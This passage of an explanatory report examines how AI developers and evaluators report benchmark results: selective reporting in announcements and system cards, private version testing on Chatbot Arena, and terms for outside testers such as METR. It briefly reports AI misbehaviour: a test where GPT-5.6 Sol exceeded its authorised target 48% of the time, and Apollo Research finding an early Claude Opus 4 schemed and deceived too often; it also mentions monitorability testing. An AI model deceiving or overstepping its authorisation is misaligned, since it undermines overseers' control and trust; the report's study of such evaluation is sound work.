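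But 180 pairs are less than 0.4% of the 49,865 in the data, and an average of zero is suspicious because some developers do publish settings. Anthropic, for example, gave the standard reasoning allowance for Opus 4.5. The comparison shows that the database has almost no information about how developers ran these tests, but it is weaker evidence that developers never disclosed that information.

#### Few second opinions

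Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database, so readers had no second score there to compare it with. The true share is probably lower, because some second results may be in papers or blog posts that nobody had added. Errors in matching names could also make two reports on the same benchmark look like reports on different ones.

Often, only third parties had reported a model's results on a benchmark. Of the 401 models with MMLU-Pro scores, 383 had only third-party results. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent tests, compared with 0.8% on safety tests. The safety figure covers only results that someone has published and added to the records, so it does not show that outsiders have tested most models for safety.

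#### How often scores disagree

The audit found that more than one party had reported a result for 1.8% of the pairs, or roughly 900. The scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of these pairs. But among the 181 groups in which several organisations had scores on the same metric, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold.

The 7.2% and 51.9% figures differ because most of the roughly 900 pairs had no directly comparable scores. At most 181 pairs could have had a matching group, but the 7.2% figure counts the rest as if they agreed. The 51.9% figure is therefore better for judging how often comparable scores disagree, but it rests on a small, unrepresentative sample and does not mean that half of all published AI scores are unreliable.

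Some disagreements are also due to chance. On a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 percentage points, enough to exceed the threshold. The audit used the same threshold for every benchmark and did not account for chance variation.

Other disagreements may come from mismatched names. In the audit's most striking example, Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact, another tester, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

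#### Thin documentation

The audit also checked 28 fields about each benchmark and its results, including the benchmark's goals, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had information for only three of the 28 fields (10.7%).

This figure depends heavily on the coalition's coverage. Much of the information comes from benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and websites, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description. Among the benchmarks on GPT-5's page, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the others scored 11%. The median benchmark had no description, so its score may be low only because the coalition had not yet processed it, rather than because its creators documented it badly.

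#### Later figures on the live site

The live site's figures have changed as the database has grown. By November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* covered 134,652 score records. Of these, 78% lacked at least one setting, and the site's figure for disagreement between parties was 21%.

The fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that developers have become more open. The later data is more than twice as large, and a few big batches of well-documented results could have lowered the percentage. The site has also changed its list of settings, which now includes the reasoning budget and the number of attempts. To measure a trend, researchers would need to apply the same checklist to the same sources at both dates.

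### The UK AI Security Institute's work with the coalition

*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) describes the coalition's work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's testing framework, Inspect AI, records many of the details that copied scores lack. Every Eval Ever can automatically import Inspect AI's logs, including the settings and the answers to individual questions.

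Most tests of AI agents limit how much computing power the agent can use before it has to stop. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising these limits changes how capable agents appear and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Two testers could therefore get different scores for the same agent only because one let it work for longer, and a record that omits the limit would not show this. Evaluation Cards now lists seven benchmarks from the study.

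### Tests that nobody disclosed

Evaluation Cards leaves a space empty when it has no result, on the principle that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information". But an empty space is hard to interpret, because the developer may not have run the test, may have kept the result private, or may have published it somewhere no contributor has looked.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. In the earlier example of selective reporting, Every Eval Ever would at first contain only the four scores the developer published. If outsiders ran the other six tests and submitted their results, readers could calculate the full average.

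Outsiders cannot do this for a model they cannot use or a benchmark whose questions are secret. They also cannot tell how many versions a developer tested before publishing the best score. Every Eval Ever keeps repeated runs as separate records, but only if someone submits them.

Developers could preregister their evaluations by publishing a list of planned tests before running them. Readers could then compare the list with the published results and spot omissions more easily. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but in the June audit that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

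## What AI companies choose to report in their own release documents

Without a published test plan, a developer can see all its scores before deciding which to announce. When it writes the release documents, it alone chooses the benchmarks, settings, tables and publication date, and outsiders who disagree must object elsewhere.

A major release usually comes with a system card and an announcement, which is a blog post or press release that presents a selection of scores to customers and the press. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and less than an hour later Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results "nothing short of impressive". That left little time to repeat any tests, or to read a system card if it was as long as Anthropic's other recent ones, which run to 200 pages or more.

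### Most benchmarks appear in only one company's announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied the announcements that 11 prominent developers published in 2025. Seven of the developers were American or European, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were Chinese. For each of 139 releases, they read the main announcement and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They counted different names for the same test as one benchmark, and for the analysis they treated models that differed only in size as a single release.

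The announcements analysed included 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. A reader comparing two companies' models from announcements alone could therefore use at most 85 benchmarks. Only about 17 appeared in the announcements of six or more developers. The most common benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the 15th most common appeared in 16%.

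The two headline percentages count each benchmark once, whether one release mentioned it or 40 did, so they make the announcements look more different from one another than they are. A benchmark can also have a single user for innocent reasons. The data includes models that generate images, audio and video, and a speech test is no use for a coding model. A benchmark may also have only one user because it is new.

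Baack and colleagues recorded what developers announced but had no access to the tests developers ran. They think the announced benchmarks are probably a curated subset of each company's internal tests, but their data cannot show whether a model scored badly on a missing benchmark or was never tested on it. The data also cannot show how many versions of a model a developer tried first, a question that also arose over private testing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In 27 of the 139 releases, the announcement highlighted no benchmark.

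Developers that used the same benchmark described it differently. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Two companies' "reasoning" scores could therefore come from tests of different subjects, such as programming and physics.

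AI developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them on their own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created. Outside criticism of a benchmark seemed to make little difference. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after this estimate.

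None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias, partly because the study excluded model cards, where developers usually report such results. The finding shows that companies kept safety scores out of their advertising, but it does not show how much safety testing they did.

### Reporting on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers model cards and system cards. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 were developers' comparisons of their own models with other companies' models.

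The researchers checked each source for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each topic from 0 to 3. On bias, for example, a report would get:

- 0 if it did not cover the topic
- 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias"
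- 2 for a score on a named benchmark with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. At release, academic developers scored 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56, and governments 0.36, so the first-party average probably includes some reports published after release. The average company score was below the score for a vague mention of a topic.

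The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for the seven topics and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it dealt with bias at length. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, and gave it zero on every topic it skipped. The scores also measure the amount of detail, not the quality of the test.

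A long document can still score badly. Anthropic averaged 0.51, below OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30, and scored zero for environmental costs, on which Meta scored 2.75. Yet *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), which gathered 22 model and system cards a year later, found that Anthropic's were the longest on average. Those cards give a lot of space to subjects outside the seven topics, such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

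Reporting on environmental impact has also declined, from an average of 2.0 for the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Different companies released models in the two periods, which may explain some of the decline. Reporting on bias has declined less steadily, and its average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data.

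Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations were often run only if they helped sell the product or affected business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common these motives are, but they are rare direct evidence that some developers leave out information because of how it would look, which is hard to establish from the documents alone.

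Outsiders can test a public model for bias even if its developer reports nothing, but they cannot measure the electricity used to train it or find out what the data labellers earned. Only 8% of developers' own reports included anything on labour, and third parties had published almost nothing on it either.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University project, gives developers points for disclosure on 100 indicators, from the data that goes into a model to what happens after release. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, Google got zero for the indicator on its five largest public training datasets. Google argued that detailed reporting on training datasets could create security vulnerabilities. Readers can see the question, the score and Google's reason together and judge the reason for themselves, which they can't do when a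 company simply leaves a benchmark out of an announcement.

### Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announced new models in autumn 2026 and published safety documents for them. The table covers Gemini 4 Argon, the first model Google announced in the Gemini 4 family.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | November 9 | November 17 | September 30 |
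| Safety document | System card, out by November 11 | System card, November 17 | Safety & Security Report, October |
| Outside testing | METR, on capabilities | UK AISI and Apollo Research, in the September card for GPT-6 Astra | Sections on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation |

Both system cards came out at about the same time as their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day of its model's launch, and Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's card two days after Anthropic's launch.

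Google's schedule is harder to judge because the company released Argon in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced that the model was "rolling out soon", and Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that a small group of cybersecurity partners would get it first. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, with no day given, so it followed the announcement by between a day and a month. Such a delay matters less while only a few partners have the model.

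Readers also need to check which Gemini 4 model a document covers, because results for Argon may not hold for Carbon. On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon, the second model, as Google's strongest. Google made it generally available on November 10.

The three companies used outside evaluators for different purposes. The Fable 5.2 card has a section on a report by METR, an independent evaluator, about the capabilities of Mythos 5.2. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards, so the report covers what the model can do without Fable's extra restrictions. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The institute also tested *monitorability*, which is how well people can detect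 bad behaviour by watching the model's reasoning and actions.

Google's report has sections on outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation, but its assessment of capabilities that could lead to a loss of human control has no such section. The company decided where each set of outside findings would appear in the report, and contracts can limit what the testers publish themselves.

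To rank models, a reader needs tests that the models share. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards both have a section on an overall capability index. Anthropic's is called AECI. OpenAI's is called the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The similar names suggest that both companies adapted the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But the companies may use different benchmarks in their versions, so equal scores may not mean equal ability.

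Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both have scores on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost, but the two scores cover different sets of tasks.

Campsie and colleagues found that even when two releases each include a long table of scores, readers may be able to compare few of them directly. Companies often choose different benchmarks, and when they choose the same one, they may use different versions, tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of reasoning.

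### Four ways to leave something out

#### Omitting a benchmark

A developer can report a type of test for one model and leave it out for the next. Meta gave detailed bias results for its early language models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2. According to Reuel and colleagues, the most recent Meta release in their data had only vague mentions of such tests. Meta may have run them and left out the results, or it may have tested less. In another part of the study, an interviewee whose employer is not named described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

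Developers can also report only one of two related tests. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should test a model's dangerous capabilities before adding safety measures, and then test whether the measures work. They found that most companies reported only one or the other. The two results are much more informative together, because a model is less worrying if it reliably refuses harmful requests or if its answers to them are useless. The researchers ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found high dangerous capabilities and high compliance with harmful requests.

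#### Omitting a rival's better setting

Suppose a developer has its model answer each question 64 times, grades only the most common answer, and gets a score of 85%. A rival model scores 80% with one answer per question and 88% with the same 64-answer method. If the developer's chart shows 85% next to 80%, both numbers are correct, but the developer's model appears better even though the rival scores higher when both use the 64-answer method.

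A milder case is OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, which described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI did not put Sol's rate with safeguards beside these figures, although that setting is closer to what customers had been using.

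If Astra also ran without safeguards, this was a fair comparison of the two models, and a useful one, because safeguards can hide what a model tends to do. But customers can't use it to work out how much safer they will be if they switch, because Sol might have gone too far in 40% of cases or in 2% with safeguards on.

#### Scoring a subset of tasks

A few missing tasks can affect a comparison of benchmark scores. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Fable 5.2's results on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard exclude nine tasks on which a weaker fallback model replaced Fable.

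The effect of excluding tasks depends on how many there are and how the fallback model did on them. Suppose there are 100 tasks worth one point each, and Fable averages 50% on the 91 that count, earning 45.5 points. The other nine tasks could add anywhere from 0 to 9 points, so its full score would be between 45.5% and 54.5%. If a rival scored 55.5%, the published gap would be 5.5 points, but the gap on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

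Excluding the nine tasks is reasonable for measuring how capable Fable itself is, but less so for informing customers, who will also get the fallback model's answers. Vals AI handled a similar problem with Fable 5 by publishing two scores, which would work here too. OpenAI did at least mention the exclusion, so readers of its announcement know the comparison is uneven.

#### Publishing late or not at all

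Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, the head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had promised the US government and other countries to publish such reports. Google did not answer the magazine's question about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

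Google published the model card on April 16, at least 13 days after people could first use the model. The card did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added that third parties had tested the model, but gave no details about who they were.

The "experimental" label mattered because if a company can offer a model to the public under that label without having to document it, the company can postpone the model card until most of the early publicity is over. The 2025 delay does not show that Google still does this, and the report on Argon is much more detailed than a short model card.

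Some models never got much documentation. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with an extensive model card, after xAI had released several generations without one.

### The companies' side

Developers have also published much that they could have withheld. The 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues collected, with supporting pages and reports, contain about 476,000 words, and the system cards among them average about 30,700. Companies started writing such documents before the law required them to report test results, and they still include many scores that have little to do with compliance.

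AI companies disclose some unflattering information. OpenAI stated near the beginning of the GPT-6 Astra card that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed and run many of the monitorability tests itself, and few readers would have noticed if it had left out the comparison. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's system card and listed the changes at the front. One correction was that Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not at "max" as the card had stated.

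These examples are evidence that companies don't publish only good news. They are weaker evidence that nothing important is missing, because a company can admit to several problems and still omit the worst. Long documents don't guarantee that readers will learn of the problems either, because an average system card takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute, and a reader can easily miss one bad result among hundreds.

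The companies have a stronger case on benchmarks that go out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. No later model can do much better on any of them, so OpenAI would have good reason to replace all three in its next announcement. None of them was among the 15 most popular benchmarks in the 2025 announcements. Within a year, customers would have learned very little about a company's newest model if it had kept reporting only the old list.

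Some of the variety that Baack and colleagues found is therefore a side effect of rapid progress. Campsie and colleagues similarly note that a company may use tests no other company uses because older ones no longer capture what it wants to measure. But the freedom to choose benchmarks also lets a developer drop one on which it has fallen behind.

A developer that switches benchmarks can make the change easier to check by running the new benchmark on its old model as well. It can also keep some benchmarks from one release to the next, as OpenAI did with Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. When it retires a benchmark, it could report the score one last time. If the score is close to 100%, readers can see why the company wants to stop using the benchmark.

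## Chatbot Arena: testing many versions in private and publishing one

A developer may be able to choose among scores even when someone else runs the test. It can enter several versions of a model before release and publish the result for only one. In April 2025, researchers reported that a few companies had been testing many unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote.

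### How votes become a score

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. Its operator later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. In each "battle", a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

A plain win rate would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. The leaderboard instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of strengths that best explains who beat whom. If one model leads another by D points, its expected chance of winning a battle between them is:

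`1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))`

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%.

Companies have good reason to quote these scores, because voters don't know which model they are judging, there is no fixed list of questions to memorise, and the result is a single number. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* listed the model's score of 1501 before its results on other benchmarks. VentureBeat reported that this score was preliminary and came from votes cast before release. The score was 17 points above that of xAI's new Grok 4.1 Thinking, a gap that corresponds to winning about 52% of battles. Google DeepMind also put Arena scores in the first row of the benchmark table for its Gemma 4 models.

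Since September 2025, Arena has sold evaluations to the AI developers it ranks, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the IT之家 news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put annual revenue from these evaluations at $100 million.

### Counting the hidden versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported the private testing in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. In November 2024, they asked the organisers why one of those models appeared in so few battles. In these discussions, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions at once.

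The researchers assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The organisers had removed unreleased models from the data they shared, so the researchers could not use these records to measure the extent of private testing. Instead, they wrote a program that started 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles should not have affected the rankings.

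The researchers found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, along with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about their identity. A model codenamed kronus identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times, but another that the researchers attributed to Meta did so only once. Some of the organisers' own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers could not identify the developers of 14 other models, and their sample of roughly 150 battles a day may have missed some versions. Meta's total may look unusually high because the study covered the weeks before Meta's model launch.

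The researchers could not see the private scores. They showed that Meta had many versions to choose from, but not that it chose the one with the highest score.

### How much luck is worth

Suppose a developer enters N versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,400. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be above 1,400.

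With s = 10, a single version has a 16% chance of scoring above 1,410. With 27 versions, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The expected value of the best score rises as follows:

| Versions tested | Expected excess over the true score | With s = 10 | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 1,400 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 11.6 points | 1,411.6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15.4 points | 1,415.4 |
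| 27 | 2.0s | 20 points | 1,420 |

The first few versions add the most. Going from one version to five adds 11.6 points, while going from ten to 27 adds less than 5 points.

An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues calculate that, for evenly matched models, s is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. For 27 equally good versions, the expected excess would be about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000.

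The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the site's estimates of the opponents' strengths are wrong, the error may raise or lower all the versions' scores together, and the developer gains nothing from that shared error by picking the highest score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 20-point excess falls to about 14. The excess is also smaller if the developer picks a version for a reason other than its score, such as cost.

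The excess also depends on whether voting continues after release. Suppose 1,200 early votes produced the 20-point excess and the chosen version then receives 3,600 new votes. If the site pools all the votes, the expected excess falls to 5 points, and if it discards the early ones, the expected excess falls to zero. But by then the developer may already have announced the inflated score.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places by chance.

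### When the versions really differ

Developers usually test versions they have trained differently. Some will be better than others, so testing helps the developer find a good model as well as a lucky score.

If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10, the measured scores will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 points. The best measured score should then be about 45 points above the average true score. On average, four-fifths of that lead (36 points) is real and the other 9 points are luck. More votes would remove only the part due to luck.

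Whether the 36 points count as bias depends on what the ranking is used for. Customers can use the better version if the developer releases it, so the ranking is informative for them. But it is a poor guide to which company generally builds better models if one company could test 27 versions and another entered only one. A company whose average version scores 1,400 could publish a score of about 1,445 and rank above a rival whose only entry scores 1,420.

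The researchers also compared two different versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both looked good in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. That 38-point gap is harder to explain by chance than the gap between the identical copies, though the margins of error still overlap.

Developers also learn from the prompts that visitors type. By running three versions instead of one, Cohere more than tripled the prompts it collected. A company could use the extra prompts to train a model to please the site's voters, even if it never publishes the scores of the versions that collected them.

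### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version for download.

Meta therefore disclosed in that sentence that the score came from an experimental version, but not that customers couldn't get that version. Elsewhere, Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had received it.

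In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons in these battles. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd a week after release, although many models had similar scores.

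Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and said this one also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users saw to early problems with the services running the model.

The Verge concluded that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. But a year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, had published a policy that limited rankings to models outsiders could access. LMArena could have applied that rule before it ranked the experimental version.

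Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. That fits the Maverick episode, but in the quoted remarks he doesn't identify the benchmarks or explain how the team chose among the 27 versions.

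### LMArena's answer to the paper

#### The size of the effect

LMArena disputed the claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The researchers had drawn random numbers around an average of 1,200 and plotted the highest. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on the spread they had chosen. In its own simulation, the benefit was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

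The revised paper applies the Bradley-Terry method to simulated battles and estimates a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions that differ in quality, though one summary box has the older figure of about 100 points from ten versions. The 50-point estimate still depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers did not know for Meta's models.

The two sides' estimates of the gain from testing identical versions are fairly close. For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the paper calculates a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates the gain. The method used for the table above gives about 14 points, and LMArena's estimate is 11. Most of the dispute is therefore about the gain from testing versions that differ.

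#### Luck or a better model

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the paper confused random error with real differences in quality. It says that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model, and that new votes remove the random error. The revised paper treats the two separately but still says that both inflate the leaderboard.

LMArena is right that a real improvement is not a measurement error. But it gives less weight to the disadvantage for companies that did not know they could test several versions. The Maverick case also shows that a developer may not release the version that won the votes.

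#### Identical models with different scores

LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the margins of error for the two copies of Aya Vision 8B. The revised paper includes them, and they overlap, as LMArena said. The overlap shows that the site measured the copies properly, but it does not resolve the complaint about selection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this ordinary variation.

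#### Equal access

LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, if the site had capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers replied in the paper that Cohere had never tested privately before this project, and that its private entries were part of their experiments. Cohere's total therefore doesn't show that smaller developers knew about private testing earlier.

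The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was public. LMArena said its rules on unreleased models had been online since March 2024. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple versions, which suggests the old one had not made this clear.

#### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different proportions of Chatbot Arena data. Between the versions with 0% and 70%, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that the gain was measured on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not on the live site. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings closely match the site's. That makes some benefit on the site likely but does not show that the gain would be as large with human voters.

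#### Publishing every result

The paper recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer could test, for example to three at a time. LMArena accepted neither proposal. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it offered to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Developers used private testing heavily at the time. On its second anniversary, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

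### The rules in late 2026

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple versions privately, "subject to our system's constraints". It sets no numerical limit. A private test works as follows:

1. Arena adds the unreleased model under an anonymous label.
2. Visitors vote until the score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model.
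3. Arena gives the results privately to the developer if there are enough votes.
4. Arena removes the model from the site.

If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This rule now applies to any model that Arena tested before release, even if the developer tested only one version. The rule is broader than the 2025 proposal, but the policy no longer specifies how many new votes are enough.

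Arena publishes an unreleased model's score only if the developer opts in. Developers have much less control once a model is public, because Arena won't pause or stop the test and publishes the score when it ends.

Other rules would make a repeat of the Maverick episode harder. A developer can get a preliminary score onto the leaderboard shortly before general release, but it must:

- announce publicly that the model will be generally available within two weeks of the score's release
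- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release
- give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days

If the developer misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

Arena has also tightened its policy wording since April 2026, when its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed a developer to choose a system prompt (standing instructions) for a public model under test. The current policy omits this provision and requires models to be available globally.

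Arena adopted another of the researchers' recommendations by keeping a public list of the models it has retired from battles. In 2025, Singh and colleagues had found 205 public models that hardly appeared in battles any more, but the official list of retired models had only 47.

But the policy does not require Arena or the developer to publish the scores of rejected versions or say how many there were. A reader who sees a preliminary score of 1,420 can't tell whether it came from the only version tested or the best of 27.

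## Outside testers before release: who may publish what they find

Arena needs a developer's consent to publish an unreleased model's score. Organisations that test unreleased models for dangerous abilities similarly depend on the developer, because only the developer can give them access, and it usually wants some control over what they publish in return.

### From access to publication

The nonprofit METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic before release. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. It also let METR use the model for ten business days and see the model's reasoning. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it.

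METR then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The summary appeared in Anthropic's system card and on METR's website, where METR added a note about these terms at the top. The note does not show what changes, if any, Anthropic made.

Some outside testers' findings appear only in the developer's document. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic could have left that advice out. Other testers publish their own reports, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

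An outside test can also remain unknown to the public. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. These precautions protect the company's release plans, but if the company then cancels the work or forbids publication, nobody outside will know that the work existed.

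Outside testers don't always name the models when they publish results. When the UK AI Security Institute released its first test results in May 2024, it identified five models from major developers only by colour. Readers could see that some models were easier to misuse than others but couldn't use the results to choose between products.

### Payment and permission

OpenAI described its terms for outside testers in November 2025. It offers them payment or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they plan to publish for confidential information and factual errors. Checking for errors is useful, but a developer could call a score an error because it thinks the tester used the wrong settings, while the tester considers the score correct for those settings.

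METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. The UK institute is a government body and doesn't need developers' money either. But a tester that takes no fee still depends on the company to invite it back.

METR has worked under at least four sets of terms since 2025:

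| METR's work | Developer's power over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen models, June 2025 | None, since METR tested released models without the companies | That no company was involved |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Redact or anonymise non-public information, or leave the project | Only those redactions it judged highly relevant |
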